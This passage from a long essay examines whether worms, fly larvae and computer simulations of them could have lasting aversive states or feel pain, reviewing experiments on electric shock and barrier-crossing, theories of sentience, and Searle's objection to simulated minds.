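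A chain of reflexes can also outlast its trigger if each step sets off the next. Anderson and Adolphs therefore suggest an "acid test" based on the idea that if several behaviours depend on one state, disturbing that state should change them all together. They model the test on the fly's daily clock, in which mutations in the clock's own genes shift the timing of many processes in parallel, while mutations that affect a single output shift only that output. Similarly, activating or silencing a small cluster of neurons in adult flies changed several aggressive behaviours in the same direction as one another.

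Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, call definitions like this one prescriptive, because the theorist chooses some features of human emotion and stipulates that "emotion" will refer to those features in animals. Which animals have emotions then depends on the features chosen. A worm that showed all four features in Anderson and Adolphs's definition would have an emotion in their sense, and someone could accept this while doubting that worms feel anything.

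### The worm after an electric shock

The worm's response to electric shock is a good candidate for a lasting aversive state. In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) placed worms on a small patch of the bacteria they eat and passed an alternating current through the agar beneath them. At 30 volts and four cycles per second, the worms sped up from about 0.1 millimetres per second to between 0.2 and 0.3 and left the food. At 75 volts, most of them slowed down during the shock and sped up when it stopped. How long they kept moving fast depended on the shock.

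| Voltage | Length of shock | Faster movement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 V | 5 seconds | For about 1.5 minutes |
| 30 V | 0.5 to 2 minutes | Throughout, and for about 1 minute afterwards |
| 30 V | 4 minutes | Throughout, and for about 30 seconds afterwards |
| 30 V | 10 minutes | For about 5.5 minutes, then normal speed |
| 75 V | 45 seconds | For more than 2 minutes afterwards |
| 75 V | 1 minute | None |

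The current can't be moving the worm's muscles a minute after it has stopped, so something in the animal must keep the response going. Tee and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Worms usually move faster when they are off their food, but they still sped up on plates covered with bacteria. The agar did not warm measurably during a five-second shock at 30 volts, and mutants that lack a channel needed for sensing temperature still responded. The team thinks the worms slowed during the ten-minute shock because their senses adapted, not because their muscles tired, since worms that received five 30-second shocks with 90-second pauses stayed fast for much longer. The response also depends on a calcium channel in the neurons. Reducing the channel there weakened the response, and restoring it only in the muscles of mutants with a defective channel did not bring the response back.

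Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues (2026) have since published the procedure as a standard protocol in *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They report that a brief shock reliably makes the worms move faster for minutes. They work in the same laboratory, so this is not independent confirmation.

Persistence is therefore well supported, but the evidence that the response scales with the shock is mixed. After five or thirty seconds at 75 volts, worms stayed fast for at least as long as after 30 volts, but after a full minute at 75 volts they did not speed up. Risley, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Modulating Behavior in C. elegans Using Electroshock and Antiepileptic Drugs*, found that electric shock caused paralysis and muscle twitching, after which the worms recovered and moved normally. A strong shock may therefore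 change a worm's speed for reasons unrelated to fear.

Tee and colleagues cite shocked worms' indifference to food as evidence of negative valence. On a plate with stripes of bacteria, the worms' speed did not change significantly as they entered or left a stripe. The team infers that the shock is bad enough to outweigh the strong attraction of food. But the worms might also ignore food because their fast-crawling circuit blocks other signals, whether attractive or aversive. They also did not head in any particular direction, so "fleeing" describes their speed rather than an escape from a place. Learning to avoid a smell paired with the shock would be better evidence of negative valence, but the team did not test for this.

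Generalization has the weakest support of the four marks. Tee and colleagues suggest that ignoring food might also count as evidence for it, since the shock changes the response to a different stimulus, but this uses one observation to support two marks. Chew and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that a strong touch arouses the worm, making it both move more and respond more readily to harmful chemicals.

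It is also unclear whether touch and shock produce the same state. The arousal after touch depends on neuropeptides, whereas neuropeptides seem to help end the response to shock. Mutants that cannot process many of their neuropeptides properly responded more weakly to 30 volts but kept moving fast for much longer after the shock ended. The mutation affects many neuropeptides at once, so it could be obscuring a common mechanism, but the worm may have two separate lasting responses to harm instead of one state with many causes. Tee and colleagues also measured only movement, whereas a decisive test would check whether one intervention changes several behaviours together.

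The simplest circuit models can't reproduce the lasting response to shock. In the four-neuron worm model described earlier, activity fades with a time constant of a tenth of a second, so the effect of a five-second shock would be gone about a second after it ended. To reproduce the response, a model needs either neurons that keep exciting each other or a chemical signal that builds up and disappears over about a minute.

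### What lasts in the larva

Larval escape has the first two marks. The movement changes as the threat gets worse, much as freezing gives way to running, and the mushroom body separates approach from avoidance. But a bout of rolling lasts about a second, and Ohyama, Zhu and their colleagues mostly measured rolling and crawling during the stimulation. Their experiments therefore do not show how long a larva stays wary after the threat has gone.

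Sensitization after a burn can last a day, but it seems to lie mainly in the skin and the nociceptors, and the experimenters measured only withdrawal. A burned larva may eat, learn and rest as it did before, in which case its sensitivity is closer to local soreness than to a lasting negative mood.

The evidence for persistence in flies that Anderson and Adolphs cite comes from adults, which walk more for some time after repeated puffs of air. Dopamine controls how long this lasts. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* reports that positive and negative treatments had opposite effects on one measure of adult flies' movement in an open arena, and that longer periods of isolation or mechanical shock had larger effects. Most of the treatments came before the test, so the effects had outlasted them. These results make a central state in the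 larva more plausible, but the adult has a different and much larger brain, so a state found in adults could not simply be assumed in a simulation of the larva.

### Crossing a barrier to reach food

If an animal has a central state that represents harm, that state might also help it decide how much harm to accept for a reward. Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, gave worms this kind of choice. They drew a ring of concentrated fructose, one centimetre across, on an agar plate. Fructose this concentrated draws water out of a worm and can kill it. Outside the ring they put two drops of diacetyl, a chemical that smells like food to worms. Five minutes later they put ten worms in the middle, and after 15 minutes they counted how many had left the ring.

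About 30 per cent of worms crossed a ring made from a 2-molar solution when there was no food smell, and 80 per cent did when there was. Mutants that could not smell diacetyl, the food smell, did not show this increase. Almost no worms crossed a 3-molar ring, even with the food smell. Fifteen minutes without food made no difference, but after an hour about half the worms crossed the 3-molar ring, and after five hours even more did.

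A small circuit controls this choice. The nociceptor ASH detects the fructose, and a pair of smell neurons called AWA detects the diacetyl. Through other interneurons, ASH excites and AWA inhibits a pair of interneurons called RIM, which promotes backing up. RIM's activity therefore works as a running total of harm minus reward.

RIM also releases tyramine, a chemical relative of adrenaline, which drifts to ASH and makes it more sensitive to fructose. The connectome does not show this influence, because RIM has no synapses onto ASH. The stronger signal from ASH then excites RIM further. Mutants without tyramine, or without its receptor on ASH, crossed the 3-molar ring about half the time when they could smell food, but avoided it normally when they could not. Restoring the receptor in ASH was enough to restore the worms' usual caution. PDF-2, a neuropeptide that RIM releases and responds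 to itself, is also necessary for this caution.

An hour of hunger makes worms bolder by reducing activity in this loop. When the team silenced RIM in well-fed worms, about half of them crossed, and an hour of hunger had no further effect. When the team added tyramine to the plate, hungry worms became as cautious as fed ones. Five hours of hunger made even the mutants bolder, so longer hunger must also act in other ways.

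Other chemical signals affect similar choices. *Antagonistic regulation of salt and sugar chemotaxis plasticity* cites evidence that insulin-like signals from the intestine make hungry worms more likely to cross a barrier, and *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* describes a gut infection that cancels the effect of hunger. In *Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli*, hungry worms stopped avoiding a repellent pheromone when the experimenters mixed it with food extract. This effect depended on the strength of the extract and also required serotonin.

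Hunger removes the tyramine that makes ASH more sensitive, so the signal of harm is weaker to begin with. The hungry worm therefore seems closer to a person who takes a painkiller before crossing hot sand to reach the sea than to one who feels the heat fully and decides that the swim is worth it.

### The simulated decision

Ghosh and colleagues also built a model of the decision. Each simulated worm has AWA, ASH, RIM and two motor neurons that bend the body. RIM affects steering and makes sharp turns more likely. When its activity passes a threshold, it releases tyramine, which builds up slowly and strengthens ASH. The team adjusted the model by hand until the simulated normal and mutant worms left the rings as often as living ones did, then ran it 1,000 times for each condition.

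In a simplified version of the loop with invented numbers, RIM's activity is the signal from ASH minus the signal from AWA. The worm retreats when this difference is above zero, and RIM releases tyramine only when it is at least 1.

1. The worm first meets the barrier when ASH's signal is 5 and AWA's is 4. RIM's activity is 1, so the worm retreats, and RIM releases tyramine, which multiplies ASH's later signals by 1.5.
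2. The fructose spreads through the agar, and the barrier weakens to 3. Without tyramine, RIM's activity would be 3 − 4, or −1, and the worm would cross. With tyramine it is 4.5 − 4, or 0.5, and the worm retreats again.
3. Now suppose hunger subtracts 0.5 from RIM's activity. At the first meeting RIM's activity is 0.5, so the worm still retreats, but RIM releases no tyramine. When the barrier has weakened to 3, RIM's activity is −1.5, and the worm crosses.

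In the full model, normal worms stayed inside a 3-molar ring only if tyramine decayed slowly, with a half-life between roughly half a minute and twelve minutes. If it decayed faster, they began to escape. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that slowly decaying tyramine acts as a form of memory that stops a worm from getting used to a danger it keeps meeting.

They modelled hunger as a constant inhibition of RIM and chose its strength so that half of the normal worms crossed, as living worms do after an hour without food. They then tested the model on mutants without the tyramine receptor. In the model, inhibiting RIM made normal worms bolder more quickly than the mutants when the food smell was present, but more slowly when it was absent. Living worms showed the same pattern, which the team had not used to set the model's other values, so this success is more impressive than that of the larval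 model of rolling.

### When a trade-off is evidence of feeling

Many researchers have taken choices like this as signs of felt pain. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, set out when the inference is reasonable. They consider only motivational trade-offs, in which the animal itself balances competing motives at the time. Evolution can also produce a fixed rule that balances them in advance. Some parasitic wasps, for instance, leave a patch of caterpillars with a probability that depends on how many they have met there. This rule works well on average without the wasp having to weigh anything.

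Better candidates come from larger animals. Balasko and Cabanac made thirsty rats enter a tunnel to drink. The rats drank more as the tunnel got warmer and as the drink got sweeter, smoothly enough for the experimenters to predict how much they would drink at a new combination. Elwood and colleagues gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. It took a higher voltage to make a crab leave if the shell was better or if the crab could smell a predator. Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between a feeder on an unpleasantly hot surface and one at room temperature. Most chose the hot feeder when its sugar water was much sweeter, and they chose before landing, so they must have relied on memory.

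Brown and Birch answer three criticisms of this evidence. One is that nobody has shown that trade-offs require consciousness, since brains routinely combine information unconsciously, as when the cerebellum controls posture. Brown and Birch accept that nobody knows whether the animals that make trade-offs also tend to pass other tests of sentience, and that it is unclear whether people can make trade-offs equally well without conscious feelings. They see these gaps as reasons for more experiments, and add that trade-offs already refute the old view of insects as reflex machines.

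Another criticism is that the test may be too easy if an animal with 302 neurons can pass it. Brown and Birch think it would be wrong to reject the test for this reason alone, because nobody can be certain that worms feel nothing. They look instead at how the worm makes the choice. In some cases the circuit has only three neurons, two sensory and one that receives input from both. The chemicals attract or repel the worm directly, and its nervous system adds up these effects. The worm shows no sign of representing food as something separate from the smell of food. Hunger changes the result by adjusting this mechanism, without the worm representing its own condition. The trade-off is therefore weak evidence of feeling, although the worm might still be sentient.

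The last criticism is that pain often makes decisions worse, whereas Cabanac thought that pleasure and pain work as a common currency that lets an animal compare a cold tunnel with a sweet drink. Pain captures attention, and people in pain do worse at tasks such as remembering letters and give too much weight to stopping their current pain. Brown and Birch reply that there are many ways to make a trade-off. Strong pain might interfere with careful reasoning but still drive an older, faster kind of choice, determined by whichever feeling is stronger.

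Brown and Birch list seven possible mechanisms for such trade-offs. Four involve feeling, such as conscious deliberation, or a competition for attention that a single feeling wins. The other three do not, such as a fixed rule like the wasp's, or unconscious states that suppress one another, which is how they describe the effect of hunger on the worm. A trade-off is therefore stronger evidence of feeling when it draws on a representation of the world, combines several senses or events at different times, interacts with attention and memory, and is replaced by a fast, centralized response as the harm gets worse. They say the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and those of nematodes have none.

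"None" seems slightly too strong. In the barrier experiment, the worm combines smell with the detection of fructose, and the tyramine loop makes the effect of one encounter last for minutes and carry over to the next. Brown and Birch could reply that combining signals matters only if it contributes to an overall picture of the situation, and Ghosh and colleagues' circuit does not seem to contain one. If a larva made a similar choice, it would be worth testing whether it could do so from memory, as the bees did.

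### Two programs that make the same choice

Two programs could each simulate a worm deciding whether to cross a barrier to reach food. The first program subtracts the strength of the barrier from the strength of the food smell at a single simulated neuron, and the worm crosses if the result is above zero. When the smell is 5, the worm crosses a barrier of 4 and retreats from a barrier of 6. The program keeps no trace of the encounter after the worm leaves the barrier.

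The second program has an aversive state, A. Each minute, A becomes the strength of the present harm or half its previous value, whichever is larger. The program subtracts A from the food smell, and the worm crosses if the result is above zero. With this program, a worm that has met no harm recently also crosses a barrier of 4 and retreats from a barrier of 6, so we can't tell the two programs apart from a single trial.

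In the second program, A also controls other behaviours. The worm eats at a rate of 10 − A, learns which smells mean food at a rate of 0.5 − 0.05 × A, and rests only when A is below 2. The table shows what happens after a brief harm of strength 8.

| Minutes after harm | A | Feeding rate | Learning rate | Rests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.3 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 | No |
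| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.45 | Yes |

The first worm would eat at 10 and learn at 0.5 throughout, and could rest at any time. The two worms would also choose differently soon after a harm. If the smell is 3.5 and the barrier is 3 a minute after the harm, the first worm would cross, but the second would stay where it is because its A is still 4.

A has all four marks. It scales with the harm, opposes approach, lasts for minutes and affects several behaviours. It also passes the decisive test, because fixing A at zero returns feeding, learning and rest to normal together. A programmer could give the first worm the same behaviour by adding a separate timer for each activity, but resetting the feeding timer would then change only feeding. A central state and a set of separate responses therefore differ in how the program works, even when they produce the same behaviour.

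Ghosh and colleagues' model falls between the two programs. Its tyramine signal lasts for minutes but changes only how strongly ASH responds. Because ASH detects many kinds of harm, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the same signal could set a worm's tolerance to other threats, which would be a limited form of generalization. The model does not include feeding, learning or rest.

A functionalist has more reason to take the second program seriously, since pain in people also lasts and disrupts other activities. But the program is still far from the kind of trade-off that Brown and Birch find more convincing. It has no representation of where the barrier is or how much harm crossing it did last time, and the worm has no attention for A to compete for. Anderson and Adolphs similarly argue that programming a robot to imitate emotional behaviour does not give it a central state, although it may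 one day be possible to create something close to such states in a computer.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the second worm feels anything. A phone in low-power mode dims its screen, checks for messages less often and slows its processor until someone charges it. This lasting state changes several functions at once, but nobody thinks the phone feels weak. A shared state is therefore not enough for feeling, though feeling could still require one.

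Brown and Birch's list gives the sceptic a better argument, because some of the mechanisms on it come in pairs, one felt and one unfelt. Feelings can compete for control of behaviour, and so can unconscious states. An animal can form habits through pleasant and unpleasant experiences, or through a reward signal that it does not feel. Brown and Birch suggest experiments to tell some of the mechanisms apart, such as comparing how much sugar it takes for a bee to accept heat it feels now with how much it takes for heat it remembers. Such an experiment could show whether a program uses memory or attention, but it would not by itself show whether the program has the felt or the unfelt mechanism, because both could produce the same choices. Deciding that requires a theory of what kind of brain organization makes a state felt.

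## What brain organization pain is said to need

Key and colleagues think a brain feels a stimulus only if it has information about its own processing of that stimulus, a theory specific enough to check against a wiring diagram. On this view, a nervous system could detect a burn, escape from it and learn from it without feeling anything, if no part of it monitored the rest. Their opponents think insects have what experience requires. Some philosophers also ask what makes a felt state unpleasant.

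### A circuit that monitors itself

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2022), in *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience*, explain the idea with a fire alarm. A detector senses smoke and switches on a siren, but nothing in the alarm has any information about how the smoke and the siren are related. They then add parts until the alarm can predict its own behaviour. The full theory has four components:

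1. A processing pathway turns a stimulus into a response, as the detector and siren do. In a larva this is the path from the nociceptors to the muscles that roll the body.
2. A forward model, which is a circuit that works out what another system will do from the input that system receives, gets a copy of the stimulus signal and predicts the pathway's response.
3. A comparator subtracts the prediction from the actual response and returns the error to the forward model, which adjusts itself to predict better next time. The prediction also goes back to the pathway and nudges it towards the expected response, which reduces noise and saves time.
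4. A second forward model predicts the output of the first. It also receives signals from the rest of the brain, so its prediction can reflect the animal's whole situation, and it sends that prediction widely. It has an error signal of its own.

Key and colleagues treat the accuracy of the predictions as a measure of how "aware" the improved alarm is. In their technical sense, a system is aware if it has information about its own inner workings. They consider all this awareness preconscious and don't claim to know what would turn it into feeling. They call the arrangement "necessary (but not sufficient)" for subjective experience, so on their theory an animal without it cannot feel pain.

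They require two models because one is not enough for awareness, even in people. The cerebellum uses forward models to control movement, yet people can be aware without a cerebellum. A single model that receives only its own pathway's input will also make mistakes whenever something else in the brain changes what the pathway does.

The theory does not require a cerebral cortex. Key and colleagues compare the arrangement to a wing, which is made of different tissues in birds, bats and insects but must have certain structural features to produce lift. Key and Brown first set out the framework in *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018), where they found no evidence that octopuses and their relatives feel pain. In the human brain, the proposed pathway runs through the posterior mid-cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. The first model is in the secondary somatosensory cortex,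 the second in the posterior insula and the comparator in the anterior insula. Key and colleagues argue that these areas have the right connections and become active in the right order, and that damaging or electrically stimulating them disturbs sensation.

One patient is hard to reconcile with this map. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone whose damage included the insula on both sides. That should have removed the comparator and the second model, but the patient still found pain unpleasant. Key and colleagues could answer that other regions had taken over, since they think undamaged cortex can learn the functions of lost areas. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test with lesions, which are its main human evidence.

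### Looking for the monitor in the larva

In the larva's nerve cord, Key and colleagues find only the first of the four components. They see no parallel processing of noxious signals, no circuit outside the pathway that monitors it, and no comparator.

In the fly larva, the Basins reach Goro, the command neurons for rolling, both through the nerve cord and through the brain. The longer route, through the brain, receives a copy of the signal and sends its result to the same neurons as the shorter one, which is roughly how a forward model and a comparator would be wired. But a comparator subtracts, and Goro seems to add, since larvae rolled more when the brain route was activated along with Basin-4. A comparator would also have to return an error to the model, and the studies described earlier report no such connection from Goro.

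The larva's nearest thing to a comparator is in its brain. Key and colleagues accept that the larva's dopamine neurons compare actual harm with the harm that the mushroom body predicts from a smell. They object that these neurons mix signals about smell and harm, so their activity can't represent only the pain of a burn. This objection is weak because a comparator doesn't have to represent pain, and the second forward model in their own scheme combines signals from the whole brain.

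Key and colleagues' better objection is that the mushroom body predicts from a smell whether harm is coming, whereas the theory requires a circuit that takes the nociceptors' signal and predicts what the escape pathway will do with it. A larva could be excellent at predicting harm from smells and have no information about its own processing. They add that flies respond normally to noxious stimuli after losing the mushroom body or the use of certain dopamine neurons. But by their own account, removing a forward model would leave the basic response in place, so a normal response doesn't rule out that the missing part was one.

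The complete map of the larval brain appeared two years after their paper. According to Dattaro, 41 per cent of its neurons, and 57 per cent of its dopamine neurons, have recurrent connections, meaning that they send signals back to cells that send signals to them. The shortest paths from sensory input to motor output cross only two synapses, while longer parallel paths cross up to eight. Fewer than 15 per cent of the neurons receive input from only one sense.

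A forward model needs a parallel path and a loop to return its errors, so the map makes it harder to argue that the larva's brain lacks the connections for a monitor. But loops have many other uses, such as keeping a signal going or switching it off. SeIN128, a descending neuron that inhibits rolling, is part of such a loop, but it responds too slowly to be predicting the roll. Finding a forward model would require recordings showing that some neurons signal Goro's response in advance and that others signal the difference between the predicted and actual response.

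Key and colleagues also look for separate brain regions that each carry out one step. That seems the wrong scale for an animal with about 3,000 neurons in its brain, where a few cells could do the computation for a step. The absence of such regions is therefore only weak evidence against pain in larvae.

Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a looser theory. She argues that pain in people depends on a network that combines nociception with memory, emotion, thought and self-awareness. Insects process noxious signals largely in parallel in two brain structures, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, and she finds little evidence of a network that coordinates them. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, are more open to the idea that insects have experiences. They review evidence that insects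 make predictions and distinguish themselves from other things, though they accept that certainty is not possible. For Key and colleagues, however, predicting the outside world would not be enough unless the insect's brain also predicted its own processing.

### The midbrain analogy

Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, think that insects have experiences. They build on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that the basis of human experience is in the midbrain, a region beneath the cortex that evolved much earlier. They argue that the midbrain produces a single model of the animal's moving body within its surroundings. An animal needs something like this because its own movements change what it senses. When it turns its head, it must distinguish the resulting shift in the scene from real movement around it. Barron and Klein claim that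 an integrated representation of the world from the animal's perspective is "sufficient for subjective experience".

Insects have no vertebrate midbrain, but their central complex seems to have a similar function. A popular version of the argument, the World Economic Forum's *Can insects teach us about the origins of consciousness?* (2016), says the central complex combines memory, bodily needs and perception. Birch, in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, classes the proposal as an argument from analogy backed by a particular theory. The analogy is between the central complex and the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps to direct the eyes and head. The argument therefore fails if Merker is wrong about people, or if the two structures are less alike than they seem.

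Key and colleagues dispute Merker's theory, noting that removing the superior colliculus has only modest effects on visual awareness in rodents and monkeys, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind. Merker's human evidence came from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cerebral cortex yet respond to some of what happens around them. Key and colleagues reply that these children often have some cortex left, and that Merker recorded his impressions of only five children, without analysing images of their brains or measuring their senses. They also point out that many such responses occur in unconscious animals and in people under ether.

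The experiments on the colliculus show that it is not necessary for vision. This is compatible with Barron and Klein's claim that midbrain mechanisms are sufficient for experience, because the cortex might be able to produce experience too. Blindness after damage to the visual cortex is more of a problem for them, because the colliculus still works and the person reports seeing nothing. Some of these people can point to objects they deny seeing, so the remaining pathways can guide behaviour without any visual experience that the person can report. Barron and Klein could still say that the midbrain provides only a basic sense of being a body in a place, which a blind person keeps. Removing the whole midbrain would not settle the matter, because the person would lose consciousness whether the midbrain produces experience or only keeps the cortex awake.

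Other researchers responded in published commentaries to Klein and Barron's (2016) *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*. Mallatt, a biologist, was mostly supportive but thought that parts of Merker's theory were controversial and needed changing. Cruse, who studies how insects walk and navigate, questioned whether insects need an integrated model to navigate. He also extended the comparison to robots, which makes it harder to claim that such a model is sufficient for experience. A robot vacuum cleaner maps the room, tracks its own position and returns to its charger when its battery runs low. Barron and Klein would presumably answer that this is not a single representation of the right kind, but they would then have to say what the robot lacks.

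Even if the argument works for bees, it may not work for fly larvae. The fruit fly's central complex takes its adult form during metamorphosis, and *The insect central complex as model for heterochronic brain development* describes the timing of its development as varying between insects. Anyone applying the argument to larvae would therefore have to identify another part of their brains that does the same job. Larvae move towards the smell of food, but they could do this by comparing the strength of the smell from one moment to the next, without any model of where their bodies are.

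Barron and Klein deny that *C. elegans* has experiences because they think it only reacts to local cues, searches at random, and cannot head for a place where it once found food. Gourgou and colleagues have since trained worms to look for food in a T-shaped maze, and the worms kept choosing the correct arm after the food cues were gone. This weakens Barron and Klein's evidence, although learning which way to turn requires much less than a mental map of the surroundings.

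### Two accounts of why pain is bad

Neither theory explains why pain feels bad. A brain could monitor its own processing, or model its body and surroundings, and still feel only a pleasant warmth when something burned it. Philosophers have two main explanations of why pain is unpleasant, and each sets a condition that a simulated worm could meet or fail.

On the evaluative account, a pain is unpleasant because it represents a disturbance in the body as bad for the person who has it. David Bain defends one version in *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2013), and Brian Cutter and Michael Tye defend another in *Tracking Representationalism and the Painfulness of Pain* (2011). The person doesn't have to judge that the disturbance is bad. For Cutter and Tye, roughly, a state represents whatever it varies with when everything is working properly, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies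 with temperature. On their view, an experience of pain represents harm because, in a healthy animal, its intensity varies with how harmful the disturbance is.

A model would therefore need a state that tracks damage and how bad the damage is for the animal. In a living worm, the nociceptor ASH partly meets this requirement, since its activity rises in response to substances that can injure or kill the worm. Pechuk and colleagues' simulated ASH does not, because the simulated worm has no body, so nothing in the program can go well or badly for it.

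A whole-animal emulation could do better. Suppose a simulated body starts with a condition score of 100 and loses 5 points for every second in detergent. Below 40 its muscles weaken, and at zero it stops moving permanently. The activity of the simulated ASH would then rise as the simulated body was harmed. Someone could still deny that a falling number is bad for anyone. It is also unclear what "working properly" means for a program. A worm's nociceptors have a function because evolution favoured worms that had them, but the simulated ones have, at most, the function their programmers gave them.

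Colin Klein, Barron's co-author on the insect papers, defends the imperative account of pain in *What the Body Commands* (2015). He argues that the pain of a sprained ankle is like an order to protect the ankle rather than a description of its condition. This explains why pain moves people to act without further reasoning, and why an ankle can go on hurting while it heals, since it still needs protection. On Klein's view, patients with asymbolia still receive the order but no longer care about the body it protects. He treats suffering as additional to pain, so his theory is better at explaining why pain motivates people than why it can be so awful.

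A model would need a signal whose purpose is to get some part of the body protected, and which can motivate the animal without forcing it to move. The worm's command interneurons, despite their name, simply trigger movement. People can disobey pain, for example by walking on a sprained ankle. A hungry worm may cross a fructose barrier, but mainly because an hour of hunger weakens the signal to avoid it, rather than because the worm disobeys that signal. A larva's sensitization after a burn is closer to a lasting signal to protect an injured part.

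A worm emulation with a body that can be harmed would meet a generous version of either condition, but so would a car with parking sensors. The sensors beep faster as the bumper approaches a wall, which tracks the danger to the car and prompts the driver to stop. The car is not a counterexample, because Bain, Cutter, Tye and Klein assume there is an experience and ask what makes it painful or unpleasant. To feel pain, a simulated worm would have to meet their conditions as well as whatever conditions make a state felt.

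### Adding the missing parts

If Key and colleagues are right, a larva lacks a particular arrangement of computations, and a programmer could supply it. Suppose that N is the signal from the nociceptors and that Goro's response, G, is always 0.6 × N. The larva's existing pathway needs no other equation. The additions are:

- a first forward model, P1 = w × N
- its error, E1 = G − P1, after which w grows by 0.05 × E1
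- a second forward model, P2 = u × N
- its error, E2 = P1 − P2, after which u grows by 0.05 × E2

The numbers are invented, and w and u both start at zero. A probe touches the simulated larva five times with the same heat, so N is 10 and G is 6 each time.

| Touch | Response G | First model P1 | Error E1 | Second model P2 | Error E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
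| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.63 | 0.38 | 4.13 | 1.5 |

After the fifth touch, w is about 0.58. If a hotter probe then raises N to 20, the first model predicts a response of 11.6, and the actual response is 12. The program has not received this stimulus before, so it can't be looking up a stored response. Key and colleagues insist that a forward model has to calculate its prediction from the input, so they don't count a stored list of stimuli and responses as one.

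The second model does nothing useful, because it receives the same input as the first. To match the theory, it should also receive signals about vibration, smell and hunger, with a weight for each, and send P2 to the parts of the program that control feeding, crawling and learning. The first prediction should also influence the pathway. For example, if noise pushed Goro's response up to 8 when the model predicted 6, the program could use the average, 7.

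A real larva would need a few more neurons to do the same thing. The nociceptors' axons would need a branch to the first model, and Goro's axons would need one to the comparator, since Key and colleagues require an exact copy of the pathway's output. Because neurons can't fire at a negative rate, the comparator would need at least two cells, one to signal a response stronger than predicted and one to signal a weaker response.

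Key and colleagues would find it difficult to call the enlarged program unaware in their technical sense, because they define awareness for "any system (artificial or biological)" and use a fire alarm as their example. They would lose their reason for ruling out pain, but they would not have to say that the program feels it, because they claim only that the arrangement is necessary for pain, not sufficient.

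They could still try to rule it out on the grounds that a computer has no neurons, since they assume from the start that subjective experience requires neural processing. That argument depends on whether computation is enough for experience, which their theory does not address. They could also say that two multiplications are too trivial to count as brain regions. That seems reasonable, but they would then need to say how large or complex a forward model must be, and the same standard would apply to the insects whose brains they searched.

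A living larva would be a harder case for them. If a biologist added the extra neurons to a real larva, much as Pechuk and colleagues added an artificial junction to real worms, the larva would have neural processing, a monitored pathway and a second monitor. Their argument would then no longer give them grounds to deny that it could feel pain. They would still say that an ordinary larva felt nothing, even though it rolled away from the same probe.

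On this theory, making a simulation of a larva more accurate would not bring it closer to pain, because the larva lacks the monitor and a perfect copy would lack it too. The program would become a candidate for pain only if the modeller added a monitor.

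## Whether a running simulation has the states it computes

Even if a programmer added the missing monitor to a simulated larva, someone could still object that calculating a process is different from undergoing it. This objection applies to every model described so far, however detailed.

### Storms and sums

The best-known version of the objection comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he pointed out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone. He thought that people who expect a simulated pain to hurt are confusing simulation with duplication.

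Searle's main argument is about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to others. If the instructions are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. A computer running the same program does only what the man does, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. Anyone who checked the arithmetic for the four-neuron worm was in the man's position. They ran the whole simulation, in which the worm met detergent and backed away, and presumably this produced no pain.

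Some of Searle's critics replied that a program would understand if it copied a brain firing by firing. He answered by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. In his view, what matters about a brain is what it can cause, and the pattern of its firing is only part of that. He compared simulating a brain to simulating lactation, which nobody expects to produce milk. But he accepted that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that Martians made of other materials might think too.

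Functionalists reply that some things are real even when a computer simulates them. A phone's calculator app simulates a pocket calculator, and it really adds. An emulator of an old games console really runs the old games. Adding requires only the right steps from the right inputs, while a storm requires moving air and water. Searle's storm comparison therefore assumes that pain, like a storm, requires more than the right steps, which is what he has to show.

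Searle would deny that even an adding machine really adds. He wrote that the machine does not know that "4" means four, so the meaning is only in the minds of its users. That is plausible for an adding machine, but nothing in the activity of the worm's nociceptor ASH marks it as meaning "harm" either. If it does mean "harm", this is because of what usually causes it and what it makes the worm do, and a program could have causes and effects of its own.

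Nociception seems to be only partly computation. A program can actually turn the strength of a stimulus into a level of activity, combine it with other signals and select a movement, just as it can actually add. But it can't detect harm unless there is harm to detect. A circuit model on a desktop computer therefore does only the processing, while the same program also detects harm if it controls a robot that heat can damage. IASP calls nociception a neural process, so a strict reader could still refuse to use the word for the robot, though this would be a little like refusing to say that a patient on a ventilator is breathing.

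Pain is harder to classify because people disagree about what it is. If pain is whatever plays a certain role in an animal's life, simulating it would produce it, just as simulating a sum performs the sum. If pain is a physical product of brains, simulating it would not produce it, just as simulating a storm produces no rain. One could consistently say that a robot larva really has nociception and that nobody knows whether it has pain.

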